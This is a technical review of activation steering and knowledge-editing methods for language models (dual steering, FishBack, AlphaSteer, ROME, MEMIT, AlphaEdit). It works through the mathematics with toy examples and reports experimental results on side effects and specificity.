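A is convex, so any point that satisfies this condition and has the required score is a minimum. As the required probe score changes, the points that minimize the KL divergence therefore follow a straight line in the dual coordinates, and usually a curve in the activations. For a small step d, e(x) changes by Fd, where F is the Fisher information, here the covariance of the token vectors under the current prediction. The condition then becomes Fd = tb, which is the formula for the smallest change when size is measured by a quadratic function. Dual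 steering extends that result to large moves.

### "He is my father"

Suppose a model can complete "He is my" with only three words, and their token vectors are (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (1, 1) for "friend". The log-odds of "mother" against "father" equal the first coordinate of x, so the probe is (1, 0). The goal is to raise the share of "mother" among the two parent words from 20% to 75%.

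| | Father | Mother | Friend | KL from start | Length of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | – | – |
| Adding the probe | 0.053 | 0.158 | 0.789 | 0.537 | 2.48 |
| Dual steering | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 2.81 |

Adding the probe raises the log-probabilities of "mother" and "friend" by the same amount relative to "father", and most of the probability goes to "friend". In the dual coordinates, the second number is the probability of "friend". Moving along (1, 0) keeps that probability fixed, so all the probability that "father" loses goes to "mother". Dual steering therefore changes the prediction less than adding the probe does, even though it moves the activation further.

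A real vocabulary contains many such pairs, including "brother" and "sister", as well as neutral words like "friend". The theorem minimises the total change in the prediction, part of which is intended. It also best preserves everything else if the prediction is *factorisable*, meaning that the female word takes the same share of the probability in every pair. Such a prediction has a concept part, the probability of female rather than male, and an off-target part, which says how probability divides among "parent", "sibling", "friend" and so on. If m is the old model's total probability for the paired words, then

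> KL(old ‖ new) = m × KL between concept parts + KL between off-target parts.

The probe score determines the new concept part, and m depends only on the old model, so the first term is the same for every move that reaches a given score. Minimising the total therefore minimises the off-target term. In the example, the first term is 0.333 for both moves, and the move that adds the probe has a further 0.204 in the off-target term because it favours "friend".

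The factorisation must hold at the starting activation and at every activation with the required score. This is demanding because the model would have to prefer "father" to "mother" by exactly the same factor as "husband" to "wife". The probe must also give the right concept probability everywhere. Park and colleagues found that the probe usually overestimated this probability along their steering paths, so the guarantee does not strictly cover their own tests.

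The objection about units applies to probes but not to the common difference-of-means vector, because that vector is a difference between activations. Adding it minimises the reversed divergence, KL(new ‖ old), for a given change in the dual coordinates along the vector. But in the reversed version, m is the new model's probability for the paired words, so steering can lower the divergence by shifting probability from those words to neutral ones, which is a side effect.

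### Dual steering on real models

To follow the straight line, software takes many small steps and recomputes the covariance matrix after each one. This fails when the model is too confident. If it gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no variation between male and female words, and no small step changes the dual coordinates in the required direction. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance. The first steps then spread probability over more words until the covariance contains some of the missing variation.

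They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with three verb endings and a switch from English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to captions. One text ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and they aimed to change the next verb to its third-person form. Adding the probe raised the probability of "to" along the way, while dual steering shifted probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When they steered a caption of a cat towards dogs, ordinary steering temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the top result.

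Across the concepts, dual steering preserved off-target predictions better by three measures: the total probability of the paired words, the off-target KL divergence and the ranking of off-target tokens. The advantage was less consistent when the direction was the difference of mean activations. For several concepts, adding that difference kept the paired words' total probability nearly constant and the off-target KL low, although the ranking of other tokens could still change. Choosing a better vector to add therefore provides part of dual steering's benefit over simple probe steering.

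### Carrying the cost back to earlier layers

Operators usually steer at an earlier layer, so the shift passes through the rest of the network before it affects the prediction. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. A small shift d changes the final activation by about Jd. With H for the Fisher information at the last layer, the KL divergence is about ½(Jd)′H(Jd), so

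> G = J′HJ and q = J′b.

Wang and colleagues' method, FishBack, puts these into the smallest-change formula. Suppose the later layers triple the first of two coordinates and leave the second alone, H is the identity matrix, and b = (1, 1). Then q = (3, 1), and adding q would mostly move the first coordinate. The smallest-change direction is (1/3, 1), which moves both final coordinates equally.

Real networks are far more uneven than this. About 18 of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions matter at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11, by a count based on how evenly the effect is spread. The same count gives between three and six of 4,096 directions in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, though it covers only the 50 strongest directions, because the software kept no others. This unevenness helps explain why crude steering vectors often work. An error e in the shift adds ½e′Ge to the change in the model's predictions,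 so a vector can point well away from the best direction and add little to that change if the error lies where the model hardly responds.

FishBack takes 30 steps, and on GPT-2 Small it recomputes G and q at each one. The formula's direction can be so nearly perpendicular to q that the concept barely changes, so the software fixes the cosine between the step and q at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models. It uses the formula only for the rest of the step. On the larger models, the unmodified direction already had a median cosine of 0.68 to 0.87, so fixing it at 0.5 turns the step away from q. The tests therefore evaluate a modified version of the theorem's optimal direction.

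Computing G exactly for an 8-billion-parameter model would take thousands of derivative calculations per step. The approximation never builds the matrix:

- To multiply G by a vector, it nudges the activation both ways along the vector, runs the later layers to see how the final activation changes, applies H using only the 1,000 likeliest tokens, and carries the result back with one backward pass.
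- It does this 140 times with random and refined vectors to find the 50 directions that affect the prediction most, and solves the problem within them.
- It keeps J fixed over all 30 steps and updates only H and q. Recomputing J was about 30 times as expensive and less accurate.

The initial search takes about 280 partial runs of the model. The Qwen3-8B experiments took about two GPU-minutes per case, where each case is a single next-token prediction at one layer. An ordinary steering vector, once computed, needs only one addition per token.

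### FishBack's results

Wang and colleagues tested three changes to English verbs, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They used web texts in which the three most likely next tokens were all verbs from their list, with a combined probability of at least 0.7. Each method steered the model until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the probability shared by the old and new forms. Whenever two methods reached the same level on the same text, the researchers compared their off-target KL. Here, this is the KL divergence over the remaining tokens after their probabilities are rescaled.

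The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL to FishBack's, followed by the share of cases in which FishBack's was lower. It covers every tested layer of GPT-2 Small but only the early and middle layers of the larger models.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42, 69% | 2.22, 69% | 1.77, 71% |
| ActAdd (difference between two prompts) | 6.52, 94% | 3.50, 85% | 2.93, 85% |
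| ITI (probes on attention heads) | 2.01, 80% | 3.08, 78% | 3.61, 88% |
| ReFT (trained intervention) | 2.67, 87% | 2.20, 71% | 1.93, 70% |
| Affine steering (Singh and colleagues) | 1.97, 81% | 2.75, 77% | 2.11, 75% |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30, 80% | 1.79, 70% | 2.45, 87% |

FishBack has the lower median in every comparison. The last row is the best evidence that the metric itself helps, because that version also recomputes q for each text and differs from FishBack only in ignoring G. Leaving J out of G, which means applying the last-layer matrix H directly at earlier layers, gave 1.4 to 2.7 times as much off-target KL as FishBack on GPT-2 Small and 1.4 to 3.6 times as much on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, too few cases reached all the targets to make this comparison.

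FishBack still loses to the simple difference of means in about three cases out of ten. The theory rules out such losses in total KL for small enough steps, but the experiments use large steps and measure off-target KL. However, the comparison excludes all cases where a method missed its target, which probably makes the simpler methods look better than they are. At the layers in the table, the difference of means reached 56% to 62% of the targets on Llama-3-8B, while FishBack reached at least 98%.

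FishBack's advantage nearly disappears at deeper layers of the larger models. Each pairing of a verb form with a competing method counts as one comparison. On Llama-3-8B, FishBack was significantly better in 15 of 17 comparisons at layer 8, 10 of 18 at layer 16 and only one of 18 at layer 24. On Qwen3-8B, it was better in all 18 at layer 18 and in two at layer 27. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G becoming less uneven, which leaves less to gain from using it. That fits the Qwen3-8B results, but on Llama-3-8B the ratio of G's largest to smallest retained eigenvalue is almost the same at layers 16 and 24, so something else must explain the drop between those layers.

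Because of the rescaling, this measure does not count probability that moves from the verbs to other tokens. Wang and colleagues prove, under a factorisation condition like the one for dual steering, that their direction minimises the whole off-target divergence, including this movement. They say the part they report makes up most of the divergence because the concept tokens have little of the probability in their test texts, but they selected texts in which those tokens have at least 70% of it. For three verb endings with unusually clean word pairs, the results show less disturbance among the other tokens, which start with at most 30% of the probability.

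### From one token to a whole answer

Both methods' tests score single next-token predictions, not conduct over a whole answer, which Ong and colleagues rate. The difference matters because small divergences add up. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write the divergence for an answer as

> KL(new answer ‖ old answer) = Σ average KL at each position,

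where the average runs over texts that the steered model itself writes. An average of 0.1 per token comes to 50 over 500 tokens. Steering also changes which words come earlier in the answer, so later predictions start from texts the original model might rarely have produced. A Fisher penalty computed on the original model's texts ignores this. Entesari and colleagues prove that the omission is negligible for sufficiently small vectors and answers of fixed length, but the guarantee does not extend to large ones.

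Their own method adds a separate vector to the final activation at each position and adjusts the vectors by trial and error to raise a reward model's score. They compared several penalties on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Reward is the score of the best answer found, and KL is the total over an answer, measured on text the unsteered model wrote.

| Penalty | Length of vectors | KL | Reward |
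|---|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 162 | 9.31 |
| Squared length | 48 | 0.9 | 8.39 |
| Sampled KL | 459 | 120 | 8.49 |
| Fisher information | 340 | 47.5 | 9.60 |

With the Fisher penalty, the vectors were 28% shorter than with no penalty, but KL fell by 71%. If KL depended only on length, it would have fallen by about half. Penalising squared length instead reduced KL much further, but the reward was below the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 unsteered answers. A weaker length penalty might have done better, since the two penalties weren't matched for strength. Even with the Fisher penalty, the total KL was 47.5 over at most 512 tokens, which is a large change to the answer as a whole.

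## What steering changes besides its target

Off-target KL measures the change in a single next-token prediction. An operator who steers a chatbot towards concise answers also wants to know whether it will stop asking clarifying questions or correcting false assumptions. Ong and colleagues tested for such effects by steering three open models on each of 67 behaviours and rating the answers on all the others.

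### A matrix of side effects

The researchers steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts and found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the model still wrote coherent text. They sampled four answers per prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in this range, using 16 prompts from each of the six prompt sets. Across 67 behaviours, this produced about 128,000 answers per model.

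A different model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings against steering strength. They then averaged the slopes over prompts and multiplied the average by the width of the strength range. Each cell of the matrix shows how much one behaviour's rating changes as steering on another goes from one end of its range to the other. Starting from the unsteered model covers only half that range, so it should produce about half the change.

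Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. For these, 33% to 50% of possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) when steering towards clear explanations of policy.

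Even at 7.5 times the usual strength, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the typical effect. The length of a shift is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. This control covered only six cells of the matrix and one random seed. The effects ranked similarly in two halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, which is better evidence that the side effects are real.

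People might not give the same ratings. A second language model's ratings agreed closely with the first's. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, agreement met the study's standard for only four.

### Is a change in length or tone damage?

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It ranges from initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching to punchy, minimal answers. Many vectors with quite different targets therefore also make the model more elaborate or terser.

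Some of these changes are hard to call side effects. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered its use of examples by 0.92 points, but an operator who asks for minimal answers has more or less asked for fewer examples. Steering the same model towards resolving customers' problems raised its use of examples by 1.04 points, which might help a confused customer and annoy one who wanted a quick fix. A change in length becomes collateral damage when it removes something the reader needed, such as a warning, or adds time or expense that nobody agreed to. Whether it does depends on what the model is for, so we can't judge that from the ratings alone.

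Length explains at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the pattern remains after adjusting the ratings for length, so length alone does not account for it. Overlapping definitions are not the main cause either, since the strongest pattern in the ratings of unsteered answers explains only 9% to 10% of their variance. For 43% to 50% of the significant effects, most of the change lies off this axis, so an operator who dismisses every change along it as a matter of style would still have those effects to consider.

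### Forecasting side effects

People often check for interference by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This measure is symmetric, but side effects often are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. No symmetric measure can predict both signs correctly in such a pair. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant explained 23%.

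Ong and colleagues' forecast treats the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour i has a steering vector vᵢ. The affected behaviour j has a probe rⱼ, which predicts the behaviour's rating from the activation a few layers later. A matrix W, fitted by regression, predicts the later activation from the one at the steering layer. The forecast is

> effect of i on j = rⱼ′Wvᵢ.

Suppose that W changes nothing, that thoroughness has the vector (1, 1) and the probe (1, 0), and that disclosure has the vector (−1, 2) and the probe (0, 1). Each vector increases its own behaviour. The thoroughness vector also raises disclosure by 1, while the disclosure vector lowers thoroughness by 1. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.32, whichever vector comes first.

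Fitting W and the probes takes only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. The researchers tested the forecasts on steering vectors whose side effects they had held out, and only for behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. For the 10% of side effects forecast to be largest, the method predicted the direction correctly in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases on the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

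Cosine similarity did almost as well on this measure, at 66%, 75% and 67%, and the difference could be chance. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking behaviours from most increased to most decreased. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast is poor at finding the biggest effects, and its top tenth contained only about a fifth of them. How much a behaviour changes depends mostly on the behaviour itself. Its average response to other steering vectors predicts the size of the change better than the forecast does, but measuring that response requires steering experiments. An operator can use the forecast to decide what to test first, but still needs to run the tests.

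### Steady benchmarks, changed behaviour

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 18 datasets. Their goals included reducing social bias and hallucination (false or unsupported statements). They measured side effects as the root mean square change in scores outside the steered area.

Reasoning scores changed by less than two percentage points on average. The largest changes were in moral and political judgements and in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand. These changed by more than ten points on Llama and about five on the other models. The direction of the change was often unpredictable. When the researchers steered against answers that conflicted with a supplied text, Gemma agreed more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones. Steering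 against bias closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, yet it changed hallucination rates on two of the models. In some tests, steering towards another goal also weakened a model's refusals of harmful requests.

Side effects can also be good, and larger than the intended effect. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a method that adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes the vector afterwards. The weights should then not need to learn the trait, because the vector already supplies it. They fine-tuned models on examples of hallucination while adding a hallucination vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, raising the vector's strength from zero to its maximum reduced compliance with one set of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while the hallucination score was still 77%. MMLU never varied by more than 2.1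 points as strength changed, so a test of knowledge alone would not have shown the drop in compliance.

This improvement may mainly reflect the vector preventing damage from fine-tuning, since the same fine-tuning without steering appears to have made the models much more compliant with unsafe requests. On another set of unsafe requests, compliance levelled off at 25% to 30%. Each setting had only one training run, but the difference between the two sets of requests is a good reason to use more than one safety benchmark.

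### How damage grows with strength

For small shifts, doubling the steering strength doubles the effect on the target but quadruples the KL divergence, as in the smallest-change formula. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives similar quadratic growth for a model's prediction loss and finds that it roughly holds in real models when the strength is near zero.

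Larger shifts behave differently. Suppose we add αv to the final activation, and let M(y) be the amount by which v raises the score of token y. The new probability is proportional to p(y) exp(αM(y)), so

> derivative of log p(y) with respect to α = M(y) − average of M under the current probabilities.

The average M rises with α because probability moves towards tokens with a high M. A token therefore gains probability until the average exceeds its own M and loses probability after that, so only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining.

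For example, a vector for enthusiasm might act on three words, "adequate", "good" and "superb", that start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and have M values of 0, 1 and 2. At α = 2.25, "good" reaches its highest probability, 0.32, and the other two words are at 0.34 each, so the language is warmer and more varied than before steering. At α = 5, "superb" has a probability of 0.94, so the model chooses it almost every time.

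Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which every token belongs to one concept, and they find similar rises and falls in eleven language models. In the simplified model, unrelated tokens peak at lower steering strengths than the target concept's tokens. This suggests a useful middle range of strengths, but that range varies by prompt, so one fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

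Whole answers show the same trade-off. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), accuracy on commonsense and arithmetic questions rose with steering strength, then began to fall. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, cite the AxBench benchmark, where stronger steering put more of the chosen concept into the text but steadily reduced fluency and instruction following. They replace the fixed vector with a small network that computes a different shift for each token in several steps. On Gemma-2-9B, this network kept fluency and instruction following high at strengths where three simpler methods collapsed, but it must be trained and has 255 million parameters, compared with a few thousand numbers in a steering vector.

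### Choosing the layer, strength and direction

The same steering coefficient can have very different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model whose activations were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 22. The researchers scaled their shifts to that length, so the same coefficients produced shifts about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 and made the text incoherent.

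Layer and strength therefore need to be chosen together, usually by trial and error. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) allow 50 trials per concept, and each trial requires generating answers and having a language model score them. Some concepts work well over a broad range of settings, while others fail after a small change in layer or strength. To save trials, the researchers check at each layer whether different prompt pairs give similar directions, and search only the 15 layers where the directions agree most. On average, this search took about 40% fewer trials to reach 95% of the best score found.

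A search reduces side effects only if its selection rule accounts for them. Siu and colleagues discard any setting that changes next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, steering was more effective against hallucination, but side effects often more than doubled. The average side effects above come from tests with the filter, so the filter limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The method in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) instead chooses a strength for each input, trying up to five and using the smallest that changes the response enough.

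Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, instead choose a better shift for a given amount of steering. They keep the activation's length fixed, require a certain cosine similarity with the steering vector, and minimise

> (new x − x)′Σ(new x − x),

where Σ is the average of xx′ over activations from ordinary text. Moving along directions that ordinary activations use heavily therefore costs more.

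At equal steering success, this gave up to 20% better accuracy on unrelated tasks than adding a vector. But rotating the activation towards the vector, which also preserves its length but ignores Σ, came within 0.4 percentage points of this method's average accuracy on all four models. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping the length fixed. The paper also reports a correlation stronger than −0.9 between its measure of the change's size and accuracy, but the comparison varies the steering strength. Stronger steering increases this measure and lowers accuracy, so many cruder measures of size would probably correlate just as well.

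### Steering only when needed

Most steering methods steer the model on every input, including those that don't need it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains that conditional activation steering (CAST) stores a condition vector that represents the situation in which steering should happen. CAST adds the steering vector only when the activation's cosine similarity to the condition vector passes a threshold. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) introduces DSAS, which varies the steering strength with the input instead of switching the vector on and off.

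In Siu and colleagues' tests, conditional steering was usually the most effective against hallucination and had only slightly more side effects than the KL filter. It did worse on bias because the bias prompts resembled ordinary instructions, which made the condition trigger too often.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also selects which coordinates of the activation to change. It first keeps only those whose values clearly differ between, say, toxic and harmless text. Then, at each token, it shifts a coordinate only if its current value is more likely under a normal distribution fitted to the toxic examples than under one fitted to the harmless examples. This avoids the problem with applying MiMiC to every activation, which is that it shifts values that are already where they should be.

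For the same permitted loss of capability, DSAS alone reduced Gemma-3-4B's toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.5%, and adding the coordinate checks reduced them to 0.5%. Adding the checks to CAST lowered toxicity from 3.7% to 2.1%. The average probability of the correct MMLU answer was then 0.569, compared with 0.570 for CAST alone and 0.586 without steering, so steering still slightly reduced MMLU performance. The gains were smaller in some other tests. In a test of stopping Qwen-3-1.7B from mentioning a chosen concept, the checks reduced mentions from 67% to 61% of their original level.

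### Leaving ordinary activations unchanged

When a steering condition triggers by mistake, the whole vector is applied. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a matrix Δ to compute the shift from each activation, so that ordinary activations get almost no shift. The method is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably while still answering harmless ones.

Let the columns of H be activations from harmless prompts. Δ must map each of them to zero, so the requirement is ΔH = 0. The researchers find the eigenvectors of HH′ with eigenvalue zero, which span the directions in which those activations have no component. They build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation lying in these directions, and set Δ = BP. Since PH = 0, the requirement holds for any B. They then choose B by regularised least squares so that Δ maps activations from harmful prompts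 close to the usual refusal vector.

Suppose the sampled harmless activations all have a second coordinate of zero, and a typical harmful activation is (4, 2). P keeps only the second coordinate, and Δ can multiply the refusal vector by half of that coordinate. The harmful activation then gets the full vector, and the sampled harmless ones get nothing. But an unusual harmless prompt with an activation of (4, 0.5) gets a quarter of the vector, because the guarantee of no change holds only for activations with no component in the directions missing from the sample. Real activations also have small components in nearly every direction, so the method treats the smallest eigenvalues as zero. As a result, even the sampled harmless activations move slightly.

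The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless questions superficially resemble harmful requests, and the last column is the share of disguised harmful requests that the model refused.

| Method | Harmless questions answered | School maths | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92.4% | 81% | 48% |
| Constant vector | 4.0% | 65% | 100% |
| CAST | 90.0% | 0% | 81% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.2% | 84% | 92% |

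The constant vector makes the model refuse nearly all the harmless questions as well as every harmful request. CAST does well on the harmless questions but scores zero on maths, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to its condition misclassifying maths problems as harmful prompts. AlphaSteer avoids both failures but misses some harmful requests that the constant vector catches. Its side effects were also small on two other models, where the share of harmless questions answered fell from 97.2% to 95.6% and from 82.0% to 79.2%. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same constraint to models that take images as well as text. Sheng and colleagues did not test AlphaSteer on large reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

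## Rewriting a fact with the least disturbance to stored ones

A knowledge edit stays in the weights for every later prompt, so ideally it should change the model's answer only when the prompt is about the edited subject. Most knowledge editors try to do this with *locate-then-edit*, which means picking a layer that helps the model recall the fact and then computing a change to one of that layer's weight matrices.

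These methods treat the feed-forward part of a layer as a store of facts. The first of its two weight matrices, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the activation into a vector called the *key*. The second multiplies the key to produce the *value*, which the layer adds to the activation. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value holds what the model associates with it, including Seattle. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, these methods change the second matrix so that the same key produces a different value. This matrix also multiplies every other key, so the change can alter other facts.

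### One edit from start to finish

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the 2022 method that Meng and colleagues used for the Space Needle, started this approach. To choose which layer to edit, they ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's vectors, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one activation at a time. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6, so ROME edits a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer. This doesn't prove that the fact is stored there, since the layer where an editor writes a fact need not be the one where the model stores it (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*).

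ROME then computes the subject's key. The key depends somewhat on the words before the subject, so ROME puts each of 50 short random texts in front of the name and averages the keys at the name's last token.

To find the new value, ROME keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the value vector by gradient descent until the model predicts "Paris" after "The Space Needle is located in the city of". A KL penalty keeps the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the old ones, so the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. ROME then changes the matrix so that it returns the new value for this key.

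### The least disturbing update

Let W be the old matrix, Δ the change, k the subject's key and v the new value. The new fact holds if (W + Δ)k = v, or equivalently Δk = r, where r = v − Wk is the required change in the value. If the columns of a matrix K are the stored keys, the edit changes their values by ΔK. ROME minimises the sum of the squared entries of ΔK.

Each row of Δ can be solved separately. If d is one row written as a column, it adds d′Cd to the sum, where C = KK′, and it must satisfy k′d = rᵢ, the matching entry of r. This is the smallest-change problem from the start of the report, with C as the cost matrix and k in place of q, so d = rᵢC⁻¹k / (k′C⁻¹k). Putting the rows together gives

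> Δ = r k′C⁻¹ / (k′C⁻¹k).

Meng and colleagues instead minimise the error between the new outputs and the stored values V. This gives the same answer if W was already the least-squares fit to those values, because then (WK − V)K′ = 0. The cross term therefore vanishes, and the new error is the old error plus the squared size of ΔK.

Because nobody has a list of a model's stored keys, ROME estimates C from the layer's inputs on a sample of Wikipedia text. The "stored facts" are therefore whatever that text contains.

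For example, suppose keys have two coordinates and values have one, so Δ is a single row. The sample contains the key (1, 0) nine times and the key (0, 1) once, so C = diag(9, 1). The new fact has the key (1, 1), and its value must rise by 1.

| Update | Change at (1, 0) | Change at (0, 1) | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| ROME: (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

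ROME's update changes the weights more but disturbs the stored keys less in total. It does this by putting nearly all the disturbance on the key that appeared only once, so facts with unusual keys get the least protection.

At any other key k₂, the edit makes a fraction k′C⁻¹k₂ / (k′C⁻¹k) of the change it makes at k. This fraction should be near 1 when k₂ is another mention of the same subject and near 0 when it belongs to a different subject. Verma and colleagues computed it for English edits to Llama-3.1-8B, with k₂ taken from the same fact in another language. It peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu, so an English edit barely changes the Hindi version of the fact.

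### Three scores for an edit

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to write into a model, and scored the results in three ways. *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the old one. *Generalisation* is the same share for paraphrased prompts. *Specificity* is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, for which the correct answer is still more likely than the new one.

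For single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96% on generalisation and 75% on specificity, which was 78% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact also scored 100% on efficacy, but 40% on specificity. Limiting how far any weight could move raised fine-tuning's specificity to 70% but cut its generalisation from 88% to 49%. In that test, keeping the weight change small protected other facts mostly by preventing the model from learning the new one properly.

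Because these scores only compare two answers, a model that produces noise gets about 50% on all three. Some later papers instead require the right answer to be the model's most likely one. A broken model then scores zero, and even an intact model can have low specificity because it often ranks another answer higher. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

### Thousands of facts at once

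Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to large batches of facts. Their method, MEMIT, has the new keys as the columns of K₁, the required changes as the columns of R, and the stored keys in K₀. It minimises

> |ΔK₁ − R|² + |ΔK₀|²,

where |·|² is the sum of squared entries. The first term measures how badly the new facts fit and the second how much the stored ones change. Setting the derivative to zero gives (ΔK₁ − R)K₁′ + ΔC₀ = 0, with C₀ = K₀K₀′, and therefore

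> Δ = RK₁′(C₀ + K₁K₁′)⁻¹.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, while MEMIT allows some error in the new fact to disturb stored ones less.

MEMIT estimates C₀ by multiplying the average of kk′ over sampled text by λ, typically 15,000, which acts as the number of stored keys. A larger λ protects these keys more but writes less of each new fact. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) shows that an update for one fact at one layer writes a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the planned change, where ρ = k′C₀⁻¹k. In the two-coordinate example, ρ is 10/9, so MEMIT would write 53% of the change. Across 500 edits, the 95th percentile of ρ was about 49 times the 5th on zsRE, a set of factual questions, and four to five times the 5th on CounterFact. Settings that suit one fact can therefore be much too strict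 for another.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. It updates them in order, giving each an equal share of the remaining change and recomputing the activations before updating the next.

The table shows scores for GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits. ROME made its edits one after another, while MEMIT made them all together.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
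|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's scores are what a broken model would get. The fine-tuned model was also badly damaged. Its efficacy was nearly perfect, but its text became very repetitive.

But corrections usually arrive over time, and MEMIT is less reliable when it makes them one by one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J with up to 2,000 facts. GPT-J lost only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but MEMIT's specificity declined continuously as edits accumulated.

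### A promise of zero change

AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) is meant to leave the stored facts completely unchanged. It uses the same constraint as AlphaSteer, with stored keys in place of harmless activations.

Here P keeps only the part of a key that lies in the *null space* of the stored keys, the directions in which none of them has any component, so PK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit changes the weights by ΔP instead of Δ. Then

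> (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

however large Δ is. Since the stored keys need no further protection, AlphaEdit minimises

> |ΔPK₁ − R|² + |ΔPKₚ|² + λ|ΔP|²,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The last term penalises the size of the weight change, which keeps the calculation stable.

The guarantee is useful only if the stored keys leave some directions free. In the two-coordinate example they leave none, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the whole space. The only update that leaves the outputs for both keys unchanged is therefore zero.

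### Why the promise fails

In real models, as in the example, K₀K₀′ typically has full rank, so its null space contains only the zero vector (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026, *BetaEdit*). Like AlphaSteer, AlphaEdit gets around this by treating small singular values as zero, in its case those below a threshold such as 0.02. Every edit therefore changes the stored values slightly, and the errors add up.

The toy example shows how this can do more harm than using no projection. Suppose we treat the smaller entry of C = diag(9, 1) as zero. P then keeps only the second coordinate, and writing the whole fact requires the update (0, 1). This leaves the value at (1, 0) unchanged but changes the value at (0, 1) by 1. The total squared change is 1.0, compared with 0.9 for ROME. No projection can beat ROME on this measure while writing the whole fact, because ROME's update is the minimum. Likewise, no single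 update that fits the new facts as well as MEMIT's can disturb the stored keys less.
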